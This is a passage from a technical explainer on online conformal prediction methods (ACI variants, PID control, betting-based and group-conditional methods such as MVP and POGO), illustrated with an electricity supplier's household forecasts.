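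### Running several step sizes at once

Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, removed the need to choose one step size. Their method, dynamically tuned ACI, runs eight copies of ACI with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128, each double the one before. In every round it does the following:

1. Average the eight levels, using the copies' current weights, and issue the interval for that average level.
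2. When the outcome arrives, find the highest level at which the interval would still have contained it.
3. Compute each copy's pinball loss from the distance between its own level and that highest level. A level that was too high costs nine times as much as one that was too low by the same amount.
4. Multiply each copy's weight by exp(−η × loss), so copies with larger losses lose more weight. Here η controls how fast the weights change.
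5. Redistribute a small share σ of the total weight equally among the copies, so that none becomes negligible.
6. Update each copy's level with its own step size, according to whether its own interval would have missed.

For a 90% target, the recommended settings are η ≈ 2.76 and σ = 0.001. Suppose volatility has risen and the highest level whose interval would have contained today's outcome is 0.02. A slow copy still at 0.10 has a loss of 0.072 and keeps 82% of its weight, while a fast copy at 0.03 has a loss of 0.009 and keeps 97.5%. After ten such days, if the levels didn't change, the slow copy would have less than a fifth of the fast copy's weight.

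The guarantee covers any window of a length chosen in advance, which is 500 rounds in the paper's experiments. It bounds the method's average excess loss relative to the best level at each moment. The bound shrinks roughly with the square root of the window's length and grows with the distance the best level travels. Unlike the earlier result for ACI at individual time steps, the guarantee does not require a fixed forecasting model or a hidden Markov model.

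However, the bound is too loose to be numerically useful for practical window lengths. One of its terms is at least 4/√500, or 0.18, even without a shift, whereas the expected loss at the correct level is 0.045. Gibbs and Candès also assume that the scores are spread out smoothly enough to turn the bound into a statement about coverage. Long-run coverage can be slightly off target when η and σ stay constant. Letting both shrink to zero restores exact long-run coverage, but the method then relies more on old data and adapts more slowly.

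Their simulations show why recent performance should count for more. They generated normal outcomes and set one-sided intervals that would have 90% coverage if the mean were zero. In the first and last thirds of the record, the mean alternated between −0.075 and 0.075. In the middle third, it alternated between −1.5 and 1.5, so intervals at a fixed level would have covered 99.7% of outcomes when the mean was −1.5 and 41% when it was 1.5.

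An earlier method by Zaffran and colleagues also combines copies of ACI, but it weights all past losses similarly. It was slow to move to larger steps in the middle third and never moved back to smaller ones in the final third, where its coverage errors stayed large. Dynamically tuned ACI adjusted its step size in both directions. When the mean never changed, it did slightly worse than the earlier method because its level kept fluctuating.

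### Starting afresh after a shift

Dynamically tuned ACI runs all eight of its copies from the first round to the last, and its guarantee suits only one window length at a time. Strongly adaptive online conformal prediction, a method by Bhatnagar and colleagues, instead starts a new copy in every round and gives each a limited lifetime.

A copy's lifetime is a constant times the largest power of two that divides its starting round. If the constant is 8, a copy that starts in an odd round lasts 8 rounds and one that starts in round 64 lasts 512. With that constant, at most 72 copies are active in round 1,000. Short-lived copies can react to a recent shift, and long-lived ones add stability when there is no shift.

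Each copy adjusts the margin directly, rather than a level. It starts from a recent margin, then raises it after a miss and lowers it after a hit, in steps that shrink the longer the copy runs (scale-free gradient descent). The method then takes a weighted average of the copies' margins. A copy gains weight when its margin had a lower loss than the average margin, and copies with a poor record get no weight.

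Bhatnagar and colleagues bound the regret in every window of k rounds, for all k at once, by 15D√(k(log T + 1)), where D is the largest possible score and T is the length of the record. A margin between 0 and D can never lose more than 0.9D per round, so the bound adds no information for windows shorter than about 2,450 rounds. It describes how regret grows with the length of the window but doesn't predict coverage over the next month. Their coverage result for arbitrary data applies only to the whole record and to a randomised version of the method, and it depends on how smoothly the weights change. A coverage guarantee for every window requires further assumptions about the distribution of the scores.

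The method was tested on the last 120 steps of thousands of series from the M4 forecasting competition. The table shows results for 4,227 daily series, using a forecasting model based on decision trees. The target coverage was 90%, and the series values ranged from 0 to 1. The last column gives the largest deviation from the target coverage in any 20 consecutive steps, averaged over the series.

| Method | Coverage | Width | Worst 20-step gap |
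|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal on all past scores | 76.9% | 0.184 | 46.6 points |
| Several step sizes, adjusting the level | 84.6% | 0.169 | 30.8 points |
| Several step sizes, adjusting the margin | 87.5% | 0.169 | 24.0 points |
| Scale-free gradient descent alone | 87.3% | 0.173 | 24.6 points |
| Strongly adaptive | 86.9% | 0.162 | 21.3 points |

The second and third rows use an earlier version of dynamically tuned ACI. Much of its improvement came from adjusting the margin directly, which helps when new errors are larger than any past one. The strongly adaptive method reduced the worst gap further and had the narrowest intervals, though its average coverage was 3 points below the target.

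Some of these gaps are due to chance. If misses were independent and occurred at a 10% rate, the worst gap in 120 steps would average about 14 points. On 414 hourly series with the same forecasting model, the strongly adaptive method had a worst gap of 14.3 points, about what chance alone would produce, while split conformal prediction had a worst gap of 25.2 points.

The design of the test also limited what any method could achieve. The daily forecasts came in batches of 30, and the outcomes became available only after a batch ended. A 20-day window could therefore fall entirely within one batch, and no method could correct its margins during that window.

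### Adding control theory

Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, treat the margin like the setting of a thermostat. Engineers often regulate machines with PID controllers, which combine three corrections: proportional, integral and derivative. The conformal version works as follows:

1. The proportional part adjusts the margin directly after each hit or miss. By default, its step size η is a tenth of the largest score in a recent period.
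2. The integral part adds a correction based on the total excess of misses since the start. The correction is mild at first and becomes infinite when the excess reaches a limit.
3. The derivative part forecasts the next score with a second model, so that the margin can widen before a predictable rise in errors.

The proportional part alone limits the coverage error in every window if the step size η is constant and no score exceeds B. The margin then stays within a range of length B + η, so the miss rate over w rounds differs from the target by at most (B + η)/(ηw). With η = 0.1B, that allows at most 11 excess misses in any window, or 2.2 percentage points over 500 rounds. But each miss then adds 9% of the largest possible error to the margin. For a household with a margin of 1.64 and a largest possible error of 4, a single miss widens the interval by 22%.

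The integral part extends the long-run guarantee to unbounded scores, but it is less useful for short periods late in the record. The allowed excess grows roughly as t/log t, so it is 7.5 times as high after 10,000 rounds as after 1,000. Angelopoulos and colleagues saw a related problem in forecasts of Google's stock price. With a deliberately small η, the integral part stabilised coverage for most of the period, but coverage swung more towards the end, when many past hits could offset a new run of misses. They suggest counting only recent misses.

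On electricity demand in New South Wales, the full controller had 90.1% coverage with a neural-network forecaster, and ACI had 89.9%. The median interval width was 0.175 for the controller and 0.426 for ACI, on a scale where demand runs from 0 to 1. At least a tenth of ACI's intervals were infinite. The controller had an advantage here because the forecaster's errors followed a daily pattern, which the second model could predict.

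The study also produced 80% intervals for COVID-19 deaths in California four weeks ahead. The official ensemble forecast had 82% coverage overall but missed in eight of ten weeks during the winter wave of 2020–21. The controller missed in three of those ten weeks, partly because its second model learned from forecast errors in other states. The controller also widened the intervals by 37% on average and raised overall coverage to 86%, so some of the improvement would have come from wider intervals alone.

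The second model can do harm when the errors have no predictable pattern, because its forecasts then only add noise to the margin. The controller also has more settings to choose than ACI does. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) combines several controllers with different settings, much as dynamically tuned ACI combines step sizes.

### When steady coverage comes from overcorrection

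Coverage close to 90% in every window is not always a good sign. In their paper on shrinking step sizes, Angelopoulos and colleagues adjusted the margin directly and compared a fixed step of 0.05 with steps that shrink as t^(−0.6). They used New South Wales electricity demand, which changes over time, and 45,000 shuffled photographs, which are exchangeable. A third method used the constant margin that gave 90% coverage over the whole record, a value nobody could know in advance.

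In moving windows of 1,000 rounds, the fixed step kept coverage closest to 90% on both data sets. Coverage varied more with shrinking steps, but no more than with the third method. On cases held out from the sequence, however, the coverage of each current margin stayed near 90% with shrinking steps but swung widely with the fixed step.

The fixed step kept coverage steady across windows by making intervals too wide after unlucky misses. The wide intervals offset the earlier misses in the average but were no more accurate for the cases that received them. Even with a perfect margin, coverage over 1,000 independent outcomes has a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points, so a method whose coverage varies much less is probably overcorrecting.

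Shrinking steps have the opposite weakness, because their guarantee for short periods loosens as the steps shrink. After any number of rounds T, the miss rate is within (B + η₁)/(η_T × T) of the target, where η₁ is the first step and η_T the latest. For a window of w rounds, the same argument gives a bound with w in place of T in the denominator, still multiplied by the small latest step. By round 10,000, that step is 0.004, so with scores between 0 and 1, the miss rate over the last 1,000 rounds is only guaranteed to be within about 50 percentage points of the target. With a fixed step of 0.05, the bound is 2.1 points.

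### A method without a step size

Liu and colleagues avoid step sizes by treating the choice of margin as a betting game. Their universal-portfolio method starts with a wealth of 1 and splits it between two imaginary stocks. For a 90% target, money in the first stock is multiplied by 10 after a miss and lost after a hit. Money in the second is multiplied by 10/9 after a hit and lost after a miss. If misses occur 10% of the time, neither stock makes money on average.

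On day t, with N misses so far, the method puts a share λ = (N + ½)/t in the first stock. It sets the margin to its current wealth times (λ − α)/(α(1 − α)). When it misses on more than 10% of days, it wins its bets, so its wealth and margin can grow exponentially. The table shows this method for a household whose errors are always 1 kilowatt-hour.

| Day | λ | Margin | Outcome | Wealth afterwards |
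|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 4.44 | hit | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.93 | miss | 1.39 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 6.17 | hit | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 2.36 | hit | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 1.19 | hit | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.69 | miss | 1.04 |

The proof uses a stricter measure, linearised regret. The slope of the pinball loss is 0.1 after a hit and −0.9 after a miss, so the average slope equals coverage minus 90%. Linearised regret is the sum of each day's slope times that day's margin minus a fixed comparison margin. In the example with margins of 3 − 1/√t, every slope is −0.9, so linearised regret against a fixed margin of 4 grows by at least 0.9 a day, even though ordinary regret stays low. Liu and colleagues proved that a suitable bound on a method's linearised regret against every fixed margin implies a bound on its coverage error.

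Their guarantee applies to the whole run, and it holds even if scores grow over time, provided they grow no faster than some power of t. If no error exceeds 10 kilowatt-hours, the miss rate is within 9.0 points of a 10% target after 500 days and within 2.7 points after 5,000. For ACI with γ = 0.005, the bounds are 36 and 3.6 points. But the 2.7-point bound still allows 134 excess misses over 5,000 days. If nearly all of them fell in the last 500 days, the miss rate in that window could reach about 37%.

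The update rule also biases coverage downward. Whenever λ falls below α, the margin is negative and the interval is empty, which forces a miss. The number of misses can therefore be well above the target number, but never more than half a miss below it.

Experiments on American Express's share price from 2008 to 2018 fit this pattern. The target coverage was 95%. The table includes an earlier betting method that has no step size and treats hits and misses symmetrically.

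| Method | Coverage | Longest run of misses | Average width | Median width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal portfolio | 93.2% | 4 | 14.8 | 11.5 |
| Symmetric betting | 92.0% | 15 | 16.9 | 12.9 |
| Dynamically tuned ACI | 95.6% | 6 | infinite | 12.6 |
| Scale-free gradient descent | 94.8% | 3 | 16.4 | 13.8 |

The universal-portfolio method recovered from misses much faster than symmetric betting. Dynamically tuned ACI came close to the coverage target, but at least a tenth of its intervals were infinite. Scale-free gradient descent had the shortest run of misses, but Liu and colleagues chose its step size after seeing the results, which a forecaster cannot do in practice.

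The universal-portfolio method's intervals are narrower partly because its coverage is lower, and empty intervals count as zero width. A fairer comparison varied the target so that the methods could be compared at the same achieved coverage. The universal-portfolio method still had the narrowest intervals on average for coverage between 75% and 95%. All these figures describe one stock's intervals over time, and the guarantee does not apply to particular groups. Bharti, Pal and colleagues (2026) extend the method to groups in *Parameter-Free and Group Conditional Online Conformal Prediction*.

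### When outcomes arrive late

A supplier that buys electricity a week ahead learns whether an interval was right only seven days after issuing it. Suppose a household becomes volatile and coverage under its old margin drops to 42%. The first miss can widen only later intervals, which apply to days at least a week away. By then the supplier has already issued the intervals for the first seven volatile days, and about four of them will miss.

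The delay also causes overcorrection. After the supplier has widened the margin enough, misses from older, narrower intervals keep arriving and widen it further. With a constant step η, a delay of h rounds lets the margin overshoot by up to h steps instead of one. The bound on the error in a window of w rounds grows from (B + η)/(ηw) to (B + hη)/(ηw). With η = 0.1B, a week's delay raises the bound over 100 rounds from 11 to 17 points. A larger step would reduce the bound's first term, B/(ηw), but make each overshoot larger.

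Errors in multi-step forecasts also tend to cluster. Week-ahead forecasts made on Monday and Tuesday share six days of unforeseen events, so one cold spell can cause several misses in a row even if the margin is right on average.

*Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* adapts PID control to forecasts made several steps ahead. It keeps a separate margin for each forecast horizon, such as one day or seven days ahead, and for each end of the interval. At time t, it updates the margins for h-step forecasts using the outcome of the forecast issued at t − h. A second model predicts upcoming errors from earlier errors at the same horizon and from forecasts made at the same time for nearer days.

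The paper bounds how far coverage at a given horizon can fall short of the target over a finite evaluation period. The bound depends on the horizon and the length of the period, and requires no assumption about how the data change. It implies that long-run coverage at each horizon is at least the target. It does not guarantee that a whole week's path stays inside its intervals 90% of the time, or that coverage meets the target for forecasts issued on a particular day.

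In tests on simulated data, electricity demand and spending on eating out, modelling the links between forecast horizons often produced narrower intervals with similar coverage, especially at longer horizons. This advantage did not always hold against an adaptive method whose step size had been tuned on the test data.

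## How can one method keep coverage in many overlapping groups?

A household can have an electric car, live in the north of the country and rent its home. If the supplier calibrates a separate margin for each of these groups, the household gets three margins. Running a separate copy of an online method for each group causes the same problem, because each copy produces its own sequence of margins. Bharti and colleagues point this out for the universal-portfolio method.

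If the supplier treats every combination of features as a separate group, no two groups overlap, but many may have few cases or none, since ten yes-or-no features already give 1,024 combinations. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) shows the problem in a simulation with three labels, any number of which may apply to a case, giving eight possible answers. With 100 calibration cases, calibrating separately for each answer left 48% of the answers with the largest possible cut-off, and prediction sets contained 6.3 of the eight answers on average. The average fell to 4.6 when the method instead calibrated for four groups (one for each label, which overlap, and one for cases with no label) and used the most permissive cut-off that applied.

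Barber and colleagues apply the same approach to intervals by giving each case the widest margin of any group it belongs to. Every group then has at least 90% coverage, because no member gets a margin below the group's own. The drawback is over-coverage. Suppose the ten volatile households among the supplier's 100 are the ones with electric cars, and half of each kind live in the north, where forecasting is no harder than in the south. Calibrating each group separately gives margins of 4.93 for households with an electric car, 1.645 for those without, and 1.93 for each region. Every household without an electric car then gets its region's margin of 1.93 instead of 1.645. This raises coverage for these households to 95% and the average margin over all households from 1.97 to 2.23, even though both regions already had 90% coverage without their own margins.

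### A table of past errors

Bastani and colleagues developed MultiValid Prediction (MVP), which gives each case a single margin and targets exactly 90% coverage in every group. It works on scores between 0 and 1, so the supplier first rescales its errors.

1. Divide the possible margins into equal ranges. Bastani and colleagues used 40.
2. For every pair of a group and a range, keep a running total of coverage errors. Add 0.1 for each hit and subtract 0.9 for each miss, counting only cases in that group whose margin was in that range. A total of zero means exactly 90% coverage.
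3. When a new case arrives, combine the totals of all its groups within each range. A positive sum means that margins in this range have covered too much for such cases, and a negative sum means too little.
4. If all the sums are positive, set the margin to 0. If all are negative, set it to 1. Otherwise, find two neighbouring ranges with opposite signs and choose at random between the boundary and a margin just below it. Set the probabilities so that the expected sum is zero.
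5. After the outcome, update the total for the chosen range in each of the case's groups.

The table gives an example in kilowatt-hours for a northern household with an electric car, with four ranges instead of 40.

| Margin | Electric car | North | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | −5.0 | −2.0 | −7.0 |
| 2 to 4 | −4.0 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| 4 to 6 | +2.0 | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| 6 to 8 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +2.0 |

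The sign changes at 4 kilowatt-hours, so MVP picks a margin just below 4 with probability 25% and a margin of 4 with probability 75%. These probabilities make the weighted average zero: 0.25 × (−3) + 0.75 × 1 = 0. The household's interval is practically the same either way. The random choice only determines which row of the table records the outcome.

This keeps the errors small because a hit reduces the deficit in one row but adds to the surplus in the other, and a miss does the opposite. With these probabilities the two effects cancel on average, so neither a hit nor a miss systematically increases the errors. The full method weights the totals before adding them, so that large errors count more than proportionally. The argument fails if many scores are nearly identical, because two almost equal margins could then have very different coverage. Adding a little random noise to the scores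 prevents this.

Keeping separate totals for each range of margins gives threshold-calibrated coverage, which means 90% coverage among cases with roughly the same margin. A method can't achieve this by alternating between intervals that include everything and intervals that are empty. Multivalid coverage applies the same requirement within each group. For example, northern households with margins between 2 and 4 should have 90% coverage, and so should northern households with margins between 4 and 6.

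Low regret does not guarantee group coverage, even when the data are independent draws from one distribution. Suppose errors are always 5 kilowatt-hours for the ten households with a car and always 1 for the other 90, and the supplier uses margins of 4.9 and 0.9. Its average pinball loss is 0.09, compared with 0.36 for the best single margin, yet all its intervals miss. Ramalingam and colleagues use a similar example to show that low ordinary regret no longer guarantees coverage once the margin depends on the case. They also prove that threshold-calibrated coverage is equivalent to low swap regret, a stricter condition, provided the scores are spread out smoothly. Swap regret compares each margin with the best alternative over only the rounds in which the method used that margin. In the example, replacing 0.9 with 1 would have lowered the loss, so the supplier's swap regret is high.

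MVP guarantees that the coverage error for each pair of group and range shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of cases recorded for that pair. No method could do much better, since even a perfect margin's observed coverage varies that much by chance. But the constant in the bound is so large that, with 20 groups and 40 ranges, a single pair would need several million cases before the bound ruled out any level of coverage. Bastani and colleagues believe that the bound's dependence on the number of groups and ranges comes from their proof rather than from the method.

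### How MVP compares with ACI

Bastani and colleagues first tested MVP on simulated data with 20,000 cases. Ten yes-or-no features defined 20 overlapping groups, and outcomes were much noisier in one of them. A single margin under-covered the noisy group. The widest-margin approach met the target there but clearly over-covered all the other groups. MVP had close to 90% coverage in all 20 groups, and its intervals were narrower in each than those of the widest-margin approach. They were narrower partly because MVP used a better forecasting model, which could be trained on all past cases, while the other methods set half aside for calibration. In a test on Californians' incomes, with groups for race and sex, all methods used the same model, and MVP's intervals were still the narrowest.

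They then compared MVP with ACI on the volatility of AMD shares from 2000 to 2020. Group 1 contained all trading days, group 2 every second day, group 3 every third day, and so on up to group 20. For each group that a day belonged to, they added random noise as large as the usual variation in returns, so day 12 received noise for groups 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12.

ACI's coverage was very close to 90% overall but too low in most of the other groups, by as much as 10 to 20 percentage points. MVP's coverage was near 90% in every group. ACI could under-cover so many groups and still come close to the overall target because it over-covered days with little noise. About 17% of days are not multiples of any number from 2 to 20, so they belong only to group 1 and are the least noisy. Without the added noise, the methods performed similarly, though ACI was slightly closer to the overall target and MVP's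 margins were more stable.

Another test used scores that rose in equal steps from 0 to 0.5 over 5,283 rounds. Each score exceeded all earlier ones, so a margin chosen from past scores would never cover the outcome. ACI kept its overall guarantee by setting the margin to the maximum of 1 in most rounds, which gave an average interval width of 1.839 out of a possible 2. MVP's margins followed the scores closely and gave an average width of 0.526, compared with 0.5 for intervals that always just reached the outcome.

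ACI's intervals are wide here because it uses quantiles of past scores. If the supplier adjusted the margin directly with a step size of η = 0.005, the margin could keep up with the rising scores at a miss rate of about 12%. The sorted test is therefore better evidence against ACI's original form than against single-margin methods in general. The test with 20 groups, however, is a problem for every method that ignores groups.

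MVP's extra guarantees made its prediction sets only slightly larger when the data were exchangeable. On 30,000 photographs, its sets contained 2.14 labels on average, with 90.2% coverage, compared with 2.05 labels and 90.5% coverage for a conformal method designed to keep such sets small.

### Adding a term for each group

MVP's table has 800 entries for 20 groups and 40 ranges, and each needs its own data. A simpler approach stores one number per group and adds up the numbers for all the groups a case belongs to. *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Jung, Noarov and colleagues, 2022) uses such sums for fixed calibration data. The method chooses the numbers that minimise the total pinball loss. Changing one group's number affects only the cases in that group, so at the minimum, 90% of the cases in each group must be covered. For the 100 households, the numbers would be 1.645 for everyone,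 an additional 3.29 for an electric car and zero for living in the north. Unlike the widest-margin approach, this gives no household a wider margin than necessary.

Ramalingam and colleagues turned this into an online method, group-conditional ACI. Each group has a term that starts at zero, and the margin for a case is the sum of the terms for its groups. Each of those terms rises by 0.9η after a miss and falls by 0.1η after a hit, while the terms for other groups stay the same.

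The table shows two updates with η = 0.5 kilowatt-hours. Both outcomes come from a northern household with an electric car. The last column shows the effect on a northern household without one.

| | Car term | North term | Margin with car | Margin without car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3.00 | 1.50 | 4.50 | 1.50 |
| After an error of 5.2 (miss) | 3.45 | 1.95 | 5.40 | 1.95 |
| After an error of 2.0 (hit) | 3.40 | 1.90 | 5.30 | 1.90 |

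The miss widens intervals for all northern households, although owning a car may have caused it. If the intervals for northern households without a car were already wide enough, their hits will gradually lower the north term again. Misses among car owners elsewhere will raise the car term, so the two terms separate over time.

Each group's term also records its coverage, because the updates add up to η times the number of misses beyond 10% of the group's cases. With η = 0.5, a car term of 3.00 means six misses too many since the start. The coverage error in group j is the size of its term divided by ηT_j, where T_j is the number of cases in the group. Coverage approaches 90% in every group as long as each term grows more slowly than the number of cases in its group.

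For scores between 0 and 1, Ramalingam and colleagues limit the terms by bounding the sum of their squares. A miss can happen only if the margin is below 1, and a hit only if it is at least 0. With k groups and α = 0.1, each round therefore adds at most 0.81η²k + 1.8η to the sum. After T rounds, the coverage error in group j is at most

√(T(0.81k + 1.8/η)) / T_j.

The limit on excess misses is the same for every group, whatever its size, so it is weak for small groups. It also loosens as the number of groups grows, even if the added groups are irrelevant.

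In experiments by Ramalingam and colleagues, the terms stayed small throughout instead of growing with √T. If a term stays between −1 and 1 and η = 1, the coverage error in a group of 2,500 is at most 0.04 percentage points. They conjecture, but could not prove, that a much better bound holds when every case is either fully in a group or outside it. When cases can belong partially, they show that a term can grow with √T. Suppose the scores are always 1 and the weight of each new case in the group shrinks as 1/(2√(t − 1)). The group's term then grows in proportion to √t, but the weight shrinks just as fast, so the margin stays near 0.45 and every interval misses.

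### Fast convergence and wide swings

Ramalingam and colleagues compared the method with MVP on three data sets, with a target of 90% and η = 1:

- AMD's share volatility, with the same 20 groups and added noise.
- Measurements of noise from 1,503 aircraft wing sections, with an artificial shift in the inputs partway through and six groups defined by position in the sequence.
- The incomes of 52,794 people, first from California and then from Pennsylvania, with 12 groups for race, sex and everyone together.

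On all three, group-conditional ACI approached the target in each group much faster than MVP, which had still not fully converged in some of the smaller groups. Larger step sizes generally sped up convergence.

The comparison measured speed of convergence, not interval width, and a step size of 1 is very large for scores between 0 and 1. Suppose each case belongs to only one group and every score is 0.25. The margin eventually cycles, falling from 1.1 to 0.2 in steps of 0.1, then jumping back to 1.1 after a miss at 0.2. Coverage is exactly 90%, but the average margin is 0.65, more than twice the 0.25 needed to cover every outcome. Unlike MVP, group-conditional ACI does not guarantee threshold calibration, which would rule out such swings.

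Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025) independently found the same kind of group guarantee in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*. They study methods that reach gradient equilibrium, meaning that the average slope of the loss goes to zero over time. For the pinball loss, meeting this condition for each group's term gives 90% coverage in every group. Gradient equilibrium neither implies low regret nor follows from it. The margin in the cycle above, for example, keeps jumping from one side of the best value to the other, with an average slope of zero but a high loss. The same kind of update can also correct the forecasts themselves by removing average bias in each group. Angelopoulos and colleagues demonstrated this on predictions of how long patients would stay in hospital, with groups defined by ethnicity and marital status.

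A version with decaying step sizes reduces the swings but, as with a single margin, responds more slowly late in the record. In the original method, a single miss raises the margin by 0.9η for each group the case belongs to, or 9η for a case in ten groups. Lyu and Cheung (2026), in *Normalization is Enough*, instead divide the sum by the number of groups the case belongs to, so the size of the margin no longer depends on that number. In their simulations with a changing linear relationship, this kept coverage closer to the target and produced much smaller prediction sets. In further tests, they traced the improvement to the division itself.

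The normalised method also has a limit on excess misses that does not grow with time, as ACI has for a single group, but this limit doubles with every additional group. According to Bharti and colleagues, with 25 groups this limit is lower than the bound for ordinary group-conditional ACI only after about 45 trillion rounds.

### Replacing the step size with bets

All these versions need a step size, and the supplier cannot know in advance what size will suit future data. Bharti and colleagues' method, POGO (Portfolios for Online Group Conformal), also sums one term per group but sets the terms with the universal-portfolio method's betting rule.

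1. Divide a starting wealth of 1 equally among the k groups.
2. For each group, compute λ = (misses + ½)/(cases + 1) from the group's past cases.
3. Set the group's term to its wealth times (λ − α)/(α(1 − α)), and add up the terms of the case's groups to get the margin.
4. After a miss, multiply the wealth of each of those groups by λ/α. After a hit, multiply it by (1 − λ)/(1 − α). The wealth of other groups stays the same.

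Suppose the only two groups are households with electric cars and households in the north. A household in both starts with two terms of 2.22, which add up to a margin of 4.44. If its interval covers the outcome, both terms fall to 0.46. The next forecast is for a northern household without an electric car, which gets a margin of 0.46. If that interval misses, the north term jumps to 3.09 and the car term stays at 0.46, so the first household's next margin is 3.55. No one has to choose a step size, because the terms scale with the wealth.

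The coverage guarantee follows from comparing two growth rates. After a miss, total wealth increases by 0.9 times the margin, which was smaller than the score. After a hit, it does not increase. With scores between 0 and 1, total wealth after T rounds is therefore at most 1 + 0.9T. But if a group's miss rate stayed away from 10%, its own wealth would grow exponentially with the number of its cases and would soon exceed this limit. The coverage error in group j is therefore at most

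(U + √(2T_j α(1 − α)U)) / T_j,

where U combines the logarithms of the wealth limit, the number of rounds and the number of groups. As with a single margin, the guarantee also holds if scores grow like a power of t, which increases U only slightly.

The table compares this bound with the one for group-conditional ACI after 50,000 rounds, with 50 groups, α = 0.1 and scores between 0 and 1. "No limit" means that the bound would hold even if every interval missed.

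| Cases in the group | Group-conditional ACI, η = 1 | POGO |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | no limit | 13 points |
| 2,500 | 58 points | 4.7 points |
| 12,500 | 12 points | 1.9 points |

For a group of 2,500, the bound for group-conditional ACI thus permits a miss rate of up to 68%, compared with 14.7% for POGO. With η = 0.01, a more realistic step size for such scores, the bound for group-conditional ACI permits a miss rate of 100%. These figures are the worst cases that the proofs do not rule out, and the simulations show that they are a poor guide to how the methods perform.

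### Simulations with 50 groups

Bharti and colleagues simulated 50,000 rounds with these same 50 groups and scores between 0 and 1. Two groups were rare, each containing about 5% of cases, or 2,500, and the other 48 each contained about a quarter. Membership in each group was independent of membership in the others, so a typical case belonged to about 12 groups. Scores in the two rare groups were higher on average, by an amount that fluctuated over time. The researchers ran each method 50 times at targets from 90% to 99%.

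All but one of the versions of group-conditional ACI and POGO kept coverage within 3 points of the target, even in the group with the largest error. That is far below the bound of 58 points for η = 1, and also below POGO's bound of 4.7 points at the 90% target. The universal-portfolio method with a single margin covered 70% or less in some groups. POGO had the smallest average margins for the coverage it achieved, and its longest run of misses in any group was within two misses of the best competitor's.

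They then added 0.6 to the scores of one rare group after a third of the rounds. The version with decaying steps, which had done well before, no longer did. Group-conditional ACI with η = 0.01 kept adequate coverage in every group, but it had long runs of misses after the shift. POGO had only short runs of misses and again had the best trade-off between coverage and margin size.

The link between terms and misses explains most of this. The affected group's term has to rise by about 0.6. With η = 0.01, that takes 60 excess misses, which lower coverage by 2.4 points in a group of 2,500 cases. The decaying step size starts at 0.01 but is less than 0.004 by the time of the shift, so the same adjustment takes roughly 170 excess misses and lowers coverage by nearly 7 points. A supplier that chose its step size during the quiet period would have had no reason to expect the larger drop.

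In a third simulation, one group's scores grew with the square of time. Several versions of group-conditional ACI with small steps missed the coverage target by more than 3 percentage points. POGO's margins were about half as large as those of the best version. Bharti and colleagues tried only four starting step sizes, so a value between them might have narrowed the gap, though they expected POGO to keep an advantage.

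### Hospital stays and share prices

The results on real data were less favourable. In one test, a neural network used measurements from patients' first day in intensive care to predict how long they would stay. The online test used about 26,000 stays, with eight groups for race, five for insurance and two for sex. The other test used predictions of the opening prices of Nvidia, Meta and other shares, with groups based on recent volatility, recent trend, weekday, month and quarter. Coverage targets ranged from 95% to 99%.

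POGO's margins were slightly smaller than those of group-conditional ACI in both tests, but its coverage was 1 to 2 points too low. Coverage of 93% to 94% instead of 95% means 20% to 40% more misses than intended, and a 1-point shortfall from a 99% target doubles them. So some of the reduction in margin size must come from lower coverage. The single-margin version of the betting rule has the same bias toward low coverage.

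The hospital test also did not involve a real shift over time. To protect privacy, the database replaces admission dates with fictional ones, so Bharti and colleagues assigned patients to the training and test data at random. The test shows how the methods handle overlapping groups, but not how they would respond to a flu season or a change in admissions policy. Some groups were tiny. Patients listed as "no charge" made up 0.02% of the test data, or about five stays, which is far too few to check whether coverage reaches 95%.

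Group-conditional ACI had the best balance of coverage, margin size and short runs of misses when its step size was smaller. POGO came close to that balance without any tuning. The main argument for POGO is therefore that it removes the risk of a badly chosen step size, even though it doesn't beat one chosen with hindsight.

### Does the supplier have to name the groups in advance?

These guarantees apply only to groups on the supplier's list. If intervals fail mainly for tenants with old boilers, and the list has no groups based on tenancy or boiler age, coverage can be 90% in every listed group and much lower for these households. No method can guarantee useful intervals for every possible subgroup, so listing them all would not solve the problem.

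A long list of groups raises POGO's bound only slightly, however, because the bound depends on the number of groups only through its logarithm. With ten yes-or-no features, the supplier could list every group defined by fixing some features and leaving the rest open. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 such groups, including the group of all cases. For a group of 2,500 cases, the bound would be 5.6 points, compared with 4.7 points for a list of 50 groups. But each case would belong to 1,024 groups, and the bound does not limit how wide the intervals become. Many of the groups would also be too small for any useful guarantee.

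The supplier also does not have to know in advance who will be in a group. Ramalingam and colleagues allow membership to depend on the past record, as long as the supplier can determine it before the outcome. One group could contain every household with at least three misses in its last ten days, which would include some of the tenants with old boilers even if nobody knew what they had in common. In their proof, only the number of groups is fixed, and the memberships in each round can be arbitrary. The supplier could therefore reserve a place on the list and later fill it with a group that an audit finds, for example by training a classifier to predict misses. The guarantee for the new group covers only cases after it is added.

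Membership can also be partial. If the supplier knows only that a household has an electric car with probability 0.7, it can count the household as 0.7 of a member. POGO then requires numerical integration in every round, and Bharti and colleagues tested it only on groups with full membership. With group-conditional ACI, partial membership can prevent coverage from ever reaching the target, as the example with shrinking weights shows.

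Another approach is to let an algorithm, rather than the supplier, choose the groups. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a classification method that looks for subgroups with unfair treatment. It can define them by nonlinear combinations of features that people might not think to list, but it guarantees coverage only for the subgroups it identifies.

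The supplier could even make each household its own group. With 100 households and scores between 0 and 1, POGO's bound on the coverage error for each household is 37 percentage points after 100 days and 13 after 500. Adding households does not improve these bounds, because each one depends mainly on how many outcomes the supplier has seen for that household.

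## How can each unit get its own margin when few of its outcomes are known?

If each of the electricity supplier's 100 households is its own group, every forecast belongs to exactly one group. In group-conditional ACI, each forecast's margin then has a single term, and an outcome changes only the term for its own household. This is equivalent to running ACI separately on each household.

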